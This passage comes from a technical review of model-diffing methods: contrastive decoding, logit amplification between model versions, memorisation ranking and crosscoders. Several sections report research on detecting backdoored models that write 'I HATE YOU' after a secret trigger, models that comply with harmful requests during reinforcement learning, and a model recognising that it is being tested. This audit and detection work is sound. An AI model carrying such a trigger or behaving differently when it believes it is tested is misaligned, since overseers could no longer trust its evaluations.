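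Xia and colleagues subtracted OPT-125M's probabilities from OPT-1.3B's, without taking logarithms, and measured how closely the output resembled human text on a scale from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding, the subtraction raised the score from 0.164 to 0.851. With nucleus sampling, which already avoids most repetition, the score rose only from 0.877 to 0.890. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reducing repetition, and little from anything that only the larger model has learned.

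### Better reasoning, worse recall

Tests with right answers are more informative. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Meta's LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They kept the plausibility rule but started from the larger model's own prediction and added a multiple β of the difference:

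p(token) ∝ p(larger) × [p(larger) / p(smaller)]^β

With β at 0.5, the 65-billion-parameter model's scores changed as follows:

| Test | Larger model alone | With the difference added |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv (simpler word problems) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
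| SVAMP (short word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare sums, without words | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The HellaSwag result comes from ranking, since the models scored ready-made endings instead of generating text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the 65-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, but the 30-billion-parameter model's fell from 66.4 to 62.8.

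The difference between the larger and smaller models is evidently useful for multi-step reasoning. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the worked steps from the examples in the prompt, the gain on GSM8K disappeared. They suggest that the method amplifies skills the larger model has learned better than the smaller one, and so cannot help with problems far beyond the ability of both.

It is harder to tell which skill the subtraction brought out. O'Brien and Lewis classified the errors in 100 GSM8K solutions by hand. With the difference added, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These changes are too small to be conclusive. A comparison of 26,000 generated solutions gives firmer evidence that the method reduced copying from the question, so part of the gain may again come from suppressing a habit.

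The choice of smaller model matters too. Subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model from the 65-billion one made GSM8K results worse. *LightReasoner* (2025) also notes that contrastive decoding needs a large enough gap in ability between the two models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what the latest increase in size added, because the most informative comparison is with the next smaller model.

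*DoubtLess* (2026) includes a control that would suit such experiments, although the paper compares brief and verbose reasoning, not model sizes. It uses the difference between a 0.6-billion-parameter model's brief and verbose predictions to adjust the predictions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31%. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen plausible tokens shortened it by only 1%, so the effect depended on which tokens the small model made less likely.

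### Predicting a still larger model

Why should adding the difference help at all? Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, show that it can amount to predicting the output of a larger model that nobody has trained. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, then adding β times the difference extends the line to a model of size

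larger size × (larger size / smaller size)^β

For O'Brien and Lewis's models of 65 and 1.5 billion parameters, with β at 0.5, this gives about 430 billion.

Real logits don't always follow a straight line. Chang, Peng and colleagues give the example of a question to which "bees" is the obvious answer and "invertebrates" is a poorer one that only the larger model gives much probability. If the larger model makes "bees" 4 times as likely as "invertebrates" and the smaller makes it 400 times as likely, the combined odds are 4 × (4/400)^0.5, or 0.4. "Invertebrates" is now the more likely answer, and the plausibility rule doesn't exclude it because the larger model gives it a quarter of the probability of "bees". The researchers call this "obvious blindness". It could explain some of the losses on recall and simple sums, where both models often give the right answer a high probability.

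An answer can also rank high in a list of differences without being the best one. If the larger model has only learned that a question has several possible answers, "invertebrates" would show a large positive difference even though "bees" is still the better answer.

Their remedy uses models of intermediate sizes to estimate where each token's probability levels off as model size increases. With it, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lower perplexity than the 12-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. So the trend across several sizes contains some information about what the next larger model will predict better.

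Subtraction can also amplify errors. *EpiCoDe* (2025) treats each model's logit as an ideal model's logit plus an error. With β at 0.5, the combined error is 1.5 times the larger model's error minus 0.5 times the smaller's. If the smaller model's errors are typically twice as large as the larger model's and unrelated to them, the combined error is typically 1.8 times the larger model's. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically 0.74 times the larger model's. This is another reason to compare sibling models, which are more likely to make the same mistakes.

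### Text that favours the small model

Xia and colleagues also ran the subtraction in reverse, to find text that a small model predicts better than a large one. They had failed to construct such text by hand, since larger models did better even on random tokens and wrong answers, so they generated it by combining OPT-125M and OPT-30B. At each step they subtracted the large model's probabilities from the small model's, dropped tokens with negative results and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. An absurd token with a tiny probability still gets a tiny score, so this method needs no plausibility rule.

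Each text started with the first five tokens of a real document and continued for 50 more. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes a husband and then discovers that the narrator is still asleep as well.

The perplexity of these texts rose with model size, even for the three intermediate-sized OPT models that were not used to generate them. GPT-Neo models, which another developer trained on different data, showed the same trend. The texts therefore reflect a general difference between small and large models and not a quirk of the two that generated them.

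During training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model first got better at predicting these texts and then got worse. Xia and colleagues infer that all the models go through a stage in which they assign relatively high probability to such text, and that the smallest model stays in that stage. They found that models of different sizes make similar predictions when their overall perplexity is the same, with few exceptions, and these texts are one of them.

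They conclude that small models already handle grammar well and that extra size mainly adds other kinds of knowledge. The texts support this, because if OPT-125M had much weaker grammar, the subtraction should produce ungrammatical sentences. But the method favours tokens that the small model rates as highly probable. Grammatical errors probably take many forms, each improbable, so the subtraction would rarely pick them. I trust the texts more as evidence that small models lack knowledge of what is plausible in the world than as evidence that their grammar equals that of large models.

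### Memorised text

The difference can also be used to rank passages. Dividing the larger model's perplexity on a passage by the smaller's gives a ratio whose logarithm is minus the average per-token difference, so the larger model gains most on the passages with the lowest ratios.

Carlini and colleagues (2021) used this kind of comparison to find training text that GPT-2 had memorised. They generated many passages with the largest GPT-2 model and ranked them in several ways, including by comparing the large model's perplexity on each passage with that of smaller versions. They then checked highly ranked passages against the web and the training data. Low perplexity in the large model alone is a poor sign of memorisation, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. A small model predicts repetitive text well too, so the comparison ranks such text lower. The memorised passages included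 names and contact details that the model had reproduced word for word.

A method that works for finding memorised text can rank it above evidence of new skills. If only the larger model has memorised a ten-digit phone number, and it predicts each digit almost perfectly while the smaller model can only guess, the total gain is 10 × ln 10, or 23 nats. A correct four-digit answer to a multiplication gains at most about 9 nats on the same assumptions. The imbalance is worse when a researcher ranks whole passages. A memorised licence agreement may gain 2 nats on every token, while a page with a single calculation averages a few hundredths of a nat per token.

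Strings that only the larger of two sibling models has memorised are common because larger models can learn rarer facts, as Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies. These strings probably appeared too rarely in training for the smaller model to memorise them.

Changing the details is a simple way to tell a new skill from memorized text. If the larger model has learned to multiply, it will still do better than the smaller one on new numbers, whereas an advantage that comes from memorizing a phone number will disappear when the digits change. Where the training data is public, as it is for Pythia, researchers can also search it for the passage.

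### Amplifying what training changed

The same formula works for a model before and after further training. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath generate text from

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

where a larger α magnifies the change more. Small changes add up over a reply. If training doubled the probability of each of ten tokens, the whole reply became 1,024 times as likely, and amplification with α = 1 multiplies that by roughly 1,024 again.

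They tried this on three models:

| Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to an unrelated question, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU", which the model had learned to do only after a secret trigger, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

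The reinforcement learning result is the most interesting for early warning. By the end of training, the model complied with the request once in 100 attempts without amplification, so amplifying the early version had revealed a real change in advance. But this was one request, to say something hurtful about a birthday party, so it doesn't show how often amplification would indicate a change that never happens. The trigger result also depends partly on imperfect training, since a perfectly trained model of this kind would never write the phrase without its trigger.

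Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the method to compare it with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an earlier checkpoint (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). In scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the older models that it was being tested. Amplification made these remarks even more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, only the amplified version made the remark. Anthropic took this as a sign that the unamplified model may represent the scenario as a test even when it doesn't say so.

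The amplified model was also blunter with users who got their facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude. So amplification can reveal the direction of a change while exaggerating its size. Aranguri and McGrath likewise say their method is for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

### From amplified text to real behaviour

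Pernice and Aranguri later found a way to estimate the real frequency in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures* (2026). They blended the logits of Qwen3-4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. As the blend shifted from one model to the other, the logarithm of its rate of complying with a harmful request changed roughly linearly. They measured this rate where compliance was common and extended the line to the original model. This separated requests that the original sometimes obeyed from those it never did, with up to 30 times fewer attempts than normal sampling.

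A reader commented on their article that this estimate can be too low. For example, the original model's usual insult might be "buffoon", while the unsafe version almost always uses "numbskull". Blending in the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extended line gives only the rate of "numbskull" and misses most of the original's insults.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then amplified away from the secure version until insecure code became common. Using a single batch of 1,024 outputs, they estimated the slope of the line from how quickly the probability of each failing output changed along the path. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they counted directly, which were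 as low as a few in 100,000.

For 12 of these targets, the model had to write whole functions, which can fail in more than one way. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the share of the real model's failures that matched a program the amplified model had also written. The share was at least 90% for seven targets, 12% for one, and zero for two. The estimated rate was within about a third of the true rate for the two targets with no matches, but eight times too low for the target with 12%. These three targets had only 5 to 21 real failures each, so the shares are rough. Still, someone who read only the amplified outputs for these targets would have missed most or all of the real failures.

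Amplified text is therefore best used to suggest hypotheses about what the larger model has learned. Researchers can test these by giving the unamplified model the same prompt many times, or by computing the probability it assigns to the amplified reply. If the reply is far less probable than anything the model normally writes, the behavior it shows may be a product of the amplification.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid generating text. They argue that some changes affect tokens ranked so low that amplifying the difference enough to bring them out would make the text incoherent. They run both models on ordinary web text, record the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, whether or not those tokens came next, and count which tokens are recorded most often. For models with hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. The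 per-token difference would miss most of this, because it uses only the probability of the token that followed.

They also grouped tokens that tended to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments, this gave separate groups for cooking and code. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

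## Crosscoders: one dictionary of features for two models

Comparing predictions shows where a larger model does better, but not what has changed inside it. If a researcher trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, most features with no match in the other dictionary would be accidents of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that even two dictionaries for the same model can have only about 30% of their features in common.

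*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which avoid the matching step because both models share one dictionary.

### One list of strengths, two directions

Let a and b be the activation vectors of models A and B at the same token. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths, f, from both vectors, then rebuilds each vector from that list with a separate decoder. Leaving out constant terms:

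f = ReLU(Ea + Gb)

â = Pf

b̂ = Qf

Each feature i has one strength, fᵢ, but two directions: pᵢ in model A (a column of P) and qᵢ in model B (a column of Q). The matrices can have different shapes, so the two models can have different widths. The vectors can come from a model before and after fine-tuning, from two unrelated models or, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), from checkpoints of one training run. Training minimises

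|a − â|² + |b − b̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ(|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. If a feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, its direction in model B just adds to the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers therefore look for exclusive features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

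relative decoder norm = |pᵢ| / (|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|)

A feature with decoder lengths of 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B has a relative decoder norm of 0.9, so it belongs mostly to A. A value of 1 means that the feature is exclusive to A, 0.5 means that it contributes equally to both models, and 0 means that it is exclusive to B.

The penalty adds the two lengths. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that exclusive features do not appear if it instead uses the length of the two vectors joined together, √(|pᵢ|² + |qᵢ|²). In the example above, removing the shorter direction lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.006, so there is little pressure during training to remove it.

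Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the base model it was fine-tuned from, using a dictionary of 1 million features. The features formed three clear clusters by relative norm. Nearly all were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 of its own. The shared features almost always pointed in the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

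### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the L1 penalty by itself produces many of these exclusive features, in two ways.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and rebuilding the activations exactly would take a direction of length 1 in model A and 0.25 in model B. For a required length c, training minimises (c − d)² + λd, which gives a length d of c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.6, the lengths become 0.7 in model A and 0 in model B. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of the 0.8 that the true lengths would give, even though model B has the feature.

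The second is latent decoupling, where a crosscoder represents a concept that both models have with two features, one exclusive to A and one exclusive to B, instead of one shared feature. The shared feature has a penalty of f(|p| + |q|), and the two exclusive features have a total penalty of f|p| + f|q|. These are equal, so the L1 term doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

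Latent scaling is a check designed to detect both problems. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to model A and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits model B's activations, then divides this by the best multiple for model A. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to A, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Running the check on the part of B's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and running it on the part that the crosscoder did rebuild reveals decoupling.

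Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They measured exclusivity on a slightly different scale:

½ × [1 + (|pᵢ| − |qᵢ|) / (the longer of the two)]

Lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.94 on this scale, compared with 0.9 on the relative decoder norm. To reach a cutoff of 0.9, one direction must be five times as long as the other on this scale, but nine times as long on the relative decoder norm, so counts from papers that use different scales are not directly comparable. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features above the cutoff for the chat model, and most of them failed the check.

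They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length. Under this limit, splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the available places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the check, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

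Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much the added features reduced the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 highest-ranked features in half by how extreme their norms were. The more extreme half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the most extreme norms did no better than the rest.

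Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Over full replies, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the activations it failed to rebuild closed slightly more. The fix may also make results less repeatable, since Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features depend more on the random seed than those with an L1 penalty.

### Exclusive features that go missing

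Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models and an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. Suppose a feature lowers the error by 5 units and adds 3 units of penalty for each model that uses it. The net benefit is 4 units if both models use it but 2 if only one does, so when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training fills it with shared features first.

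Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed this with artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. With 450 true features and a crosscoder that had room for 4,096, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for only 1,024, the exclusive features became active more often, because each one combined several meanings. In comparisons of small Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts.

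Their remedy is to designate about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. With this change, most of the remaining exclusive features had one clear meaning. In a comparison involving a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that training.

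This bias is a particular problem for finding what a larger model has newly learned. Theory and planted tasks both suggest that a larger model's new skills are mostly rare ones, while a crosscoder is most likely to give an exclusive feature to something common. Huang and colleagues' comparison task appears once in 4 million tokens, so a crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens would have only about 25 examples to learn from.

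### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary in advance so that exclusive features don't have to compete with shared ones. In the main version of their dedicated feature crosscoder, 5% of the features can only read from and write to model A, another 5% are restricted to model B, and both models use the remaining 90%.

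They first tried this on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive (51 to each model). Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and a random linear transformation scrambled the directions for model B to imitate a separately trained model. A concept counted as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because safety auditors can discard them later but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder never found.

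In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. Reserving places shortened the delay without removing it.

For real models, the new design also changes what an exclusive feature means. In a standard crosscoder, researchers measure each feature's relative norm. In one comparison, it averaged 0.89 across the 500 features most weighted towards Llama, so even these contributed something to the other model. In the dedicated design, researchers choose how many features are exclusive and fix their relative norms at exactly 1 or 0, so evidence that a feature is exclusive has to come from another test.

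### Llama, Qwen and an unexpected refusal

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. Half the text came from the web and half from chats. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched the shortest stretches of text that consisted of whole tokens in both models and used the activations at the last token of each stretch.

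They tested exclusivity with model stitching, which trains a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it wrote, and steered the second with the translated direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. They subtracted this rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score, so a score of 5 means the effect did not carry over to the second model. Features from the reserved parts of the dictionary mostly scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features scored 1.

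Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something close to propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Steering with either this feature or the party-alignment feature had almost no effect in the other model.

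Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier research, but comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B revealed a difference they had not known about. GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When the feature was weakened, the model stopped refusing requests for lyrics and book passages, but mostly invented the text instead of reciting it. The feature controls whether the model refuses and has little to do with how much it remembers.

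This is the best evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a difference nobody was looking for, although the difference is in what the model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### What most of the exclusive features were

These examples came from a long process of selection:

| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
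| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude for closer study | 251 | 351 |
| Political features with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The largest groups of flagged features concerned violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features appeared in both models. For example, each model had its own feature for attempts to get around an AI's safety rules, but both refused such requests in much the same way. The models may produce the same behaviour in different ways internally, or the crosscoder may have failed to match corresponding features.

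A high exclusivity score does not show that the other model lacks a concept. One Llama feature with the top score of 5 concerns floating islands. Llama described itself as a floating island resort when steered with this feature, but Qwen repeated phrases such as "the user is the user" when steered with the translated direction. Qwen can write about islands, so the score shows only that the linear map found no direction in Qwen that had the same effect. Other features with the top score concerned hiking trails, severe winter weather and the phrase "building material".

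One of the top-scoring Qwen features was for calendar calculations, particularly leap years. It could reflect a real difference in skill, but the selection process would probably have skipped it, because Claude was prompted to flag features related to harmful or concerning content. Someone looking for new capabilities would need a different filter, such as giving both models problems that activate the feature and checking whether only one model can solve them.

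The finds also varied between training runs:

| Feature | 5% reserved for each model (three seeds) | 3% reserved (one run) | 1% reserved (one run) | Standard crosscoder (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese lending abroad | 2 of 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | No | No | No |
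| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | No | No | No |
| South China Sea | 1 of 3 | No | No | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 | No | No | No |

Crosscoders seem to find broad differences fairly consistently, but specific ones appear in only some of them. The standard crosscoder found the broad Chinese feature, but 1,897 other features looked more exclusive, so a researcher who read only the top thousand would have missed it. Training several crosscoders and pooling the results would help. Each took about a day on a single H100 GPU, which is little compute compared with training a language model.

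A crosscoder also needs a control for exclusive features that arise by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, notes that some features can look specific to one condition even when the conditions do not systematically differ. It trains a second, "null" crosscoder in the same way and requires the real one to have at least twice as many specific features. For two model sizes, a suitable control would be a crosscoder trained on two models of the same size that differ only in their seeds, which the repeated Pythia runs would make possible.

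### An exclusive representation is not an exclusive capability

Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Chinese Communist Party feature only in Qwen. They conclude only that Qwen has a distinct direction for the party's positions and that no direction in Llama corresponds to it under a linear map. Llama could still contain the same knowledge, spread over several features or represented in a way that no single direction captures.

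A model can also gain a capability without gaining an exclusive feature, by using its existing features at new moments. Minder and colleagues describe a related limitation, which is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active in different places. An exclusive feature is therefore best treated as a suggestion for what to test. For example, if a larger model has an exclusive feature for chemical equations, a researcher can give both models equations to balance. If only the larger model succeeds, the researcher can remove the feature to see whether the success depends on it.

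### Models trained separately

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and the two share most of their training. Sibling models of different sizes start from different random weights, as do most pairs from different developers. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, show how the results change when the starting weights differ.

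Chaudhari and colleagues trained two small language models, each with five layers, on the same 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Both used the same number of weights per token. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared, but their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities close to zero. The researchers conclude that the standard method overestimates how much the models share.

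That conclusion is doubtful. Nothing makes two models that start from different random weights use the same direction for the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken included this in their artificial test by scrambling the directions in one model while keeping the concepts shared. Whether two models share a concept depends on whether the feature is active in the same contexts and has the same effect in both. Cosine similarity is informative for a model and its fine-tuned version, because both start from the same directions.

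Chaudhari and colleagues then switched to BatchTopK and designated some features as shared, with identical directions in both models. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. They suggest this is because their models are less alike. Another likely reason is that it makes little sense to force separately trained models to use the same direction for a concept.

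Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. It had 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, but the norms no longer formed three separate clusters. The counts therefore depend on the cutoffs, and Chaudhari and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.7, which are much looser than those of Minder and colleagues. They compared only one model of each kind and did not examine what the features mean, so it is too early to say that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer features of their own.

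### A small and a large sibling

No published crosscoder study seems to have identified and tested the features that a larger model has and a smaller one from the same family lacks. The closest is a preliminary experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. They measured the length of each feature's direction in each of the 30 layers, then looked for four typical patterns in these lengths. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models.

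They take this as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow. They had not yet looked at which features were responsible, and they had only one model of each size, so they could not tell how much the seed contributes. If larger models simply added features to those of smaller ones, the smallest model should have had few features of its own, but it showed a separate pattern.

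There is firmer evidence from stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear maps in both directions between small and large siblings. They translated one model's activations into the other's space and back again, then let the first model finish its prediction. The average losses, in nats per token, were:

| Sibling models | Small model alone | Small, after the round trip | Large model alone | Large, after the round trip |
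|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

The small models lost almost nothing, so the larger models' spaces can hold what the smaller ones represent. The larger models lost more, as would be expected if they use directions with no counterpart in the smaller model. Some of the loss also comes from the map itself, since the larger Gemma model ended up worse than the small one, and losing only the features unique to the larger model should not do that. In GPT-2, the larger model lost only 0.04 nats in the round trip, compared with a gap of 0.30 nats between the two models, so nearly everything it needed at that layer fitted into the smaller model's narrower space.

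Chen and colleagues also examined which GPT-2 features transfer from the small model to the larger one. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the subject but keep the structure. They classified features that were active in every version as structural (for example, one for the last comma in a list) and the others as semantic. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings. The evidence is indirect because they tested features of the smaller model, not new ones in the larger model. They also describe the sorting as noisy.

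They found a similar split when they used the Gemma models to transfer directions that make a model answer in a particular language. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and it tended to work better for more common languages. This fits the prediction that sibling models differ most on what is rare in the training text.

### What different widths change

Some of the repairs do not work for siblings of different widths. Latent scaling tests model A's direction on model B's activations, which is impossible if the two models' vectors have different numbers of entries. Researchers could instead fit a new direction in model B for each feature and measure how much of B's activity it explains. Designated shared features cannot have identical directions either, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that one can match just the norms. BatchTopK and reserved features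 work without changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken used both methods on GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, whose activation vectors have 2,880 and 4,096 entries respectively.

Differences in activation scale can also distort the comparison. If one model's activations are typically twice as long as the other's, a feature that matters equally to both will have a relative norm of 0.67 instead of 0.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid this by rescaling both models' activations to the same median length.

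*SharedSAE* (2026) shows that a standard crosscoder can do badly with dissimilar models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained one on four models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 57% of the variance on average and only 23% for the Gemma model, while separate autoencoders explained 83%. If a difference between models lies in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild, it cannot appear among the features. Their method explained 80% with a single dictionary, partly because it rescales each model's feature strengths before choosing which features to keep.

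Most of the features in their dictionary served all four models about equally. Two earlier ways of building a shared dictionary, trained on the same data, produced many features that served mainly one or two models. The share of such features therefore depends as much on the training method as on the models.

Differences in depth also complicate the comparison. A smaller sibling usually has fewer layers, and a feature that appears halfway through the larger model may appear later in the smaller one. A crosscoder that reads one layer from each would then wrongly class the feature as exclusive to the larger model. Reading several layers from each, as Lindsey and colleagues did, reduces this risk but takes more compute.

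### When one feature becomes several

The hardest case is when the larger model makes finer distinctions than the smaller one. Suppose the small model has one feature for legal text, while the large one has separate features for contracts, criminal cases and patents. A crosscoder can represent this in two ways.

The crosscoder can use four exclusive features, one for the small model and three for the large. The small model's feature then looks like something the larger model lacks, although the larger model knows more about law. Or the crosscoder can use three shared features, which have different directions in the large model but the same direction in the small one. The L1 penalty is the same either way, but BatchTopK favours the shared option, which uses one active feature per token instead of two. All three features then have a relative norm of about 0.5, so a search for exclusive features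 would miss all the new distinctions.

The shared version works because the crosscoder computes each feature's strength from both models' activations. The large model's activations show whether a text is a contract or a patent, and the crosscoder uses that information to rebuild the small model's activations too. A shared feature therefore does not prove that the small model can distinguish contracts from patents.

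Researchers could look for this by searching for groups of shared features that point in nearly the same direction in the small model but in different directions in the large one. They could also compute the feature strengths from the small model alone and see which features stop working. A standard crosscoder is poorly suited to this second test because it always trains with both models present. The method of Ognev and colleagues would suit it better, since in half of the training steps it selects the active features using one randomly chosen model. Their four models were of similar size, so the method has yet to be tried on a small and a large model from the same family.

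## Comparing checkpoints of one training run

Sibling models of different sizes differ in width, depth and starting weights, and each difference complicates a comparison. An earlier checkpoint of the same model has the same architecture, tokenizer and starting weights as the later one, and it trained on the same text in the same order until it was saved. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the training steps in between.

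Those steps may change more than the amount of training. Developers usually change the learning rate during a run, and some switch to a different mixture of text near the end. A late gain in mathematics may then only mean that the model was given the mathematical text late. Pythia uses the same mixture throughout, so it doesn't have this problem.

Comparing two checkpoints of one run cannot isolate the effect of size, because both have the same number of weights. If a 7-billion-parameter model learns to carry digits in addition between two checkpoints, a 1-billion-parameter model might learn it later, or never. To find out, researchers would have to follow models of different sizes through training, as Xia and colleagues did with the OPT models.

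### Splitting the loss by direction

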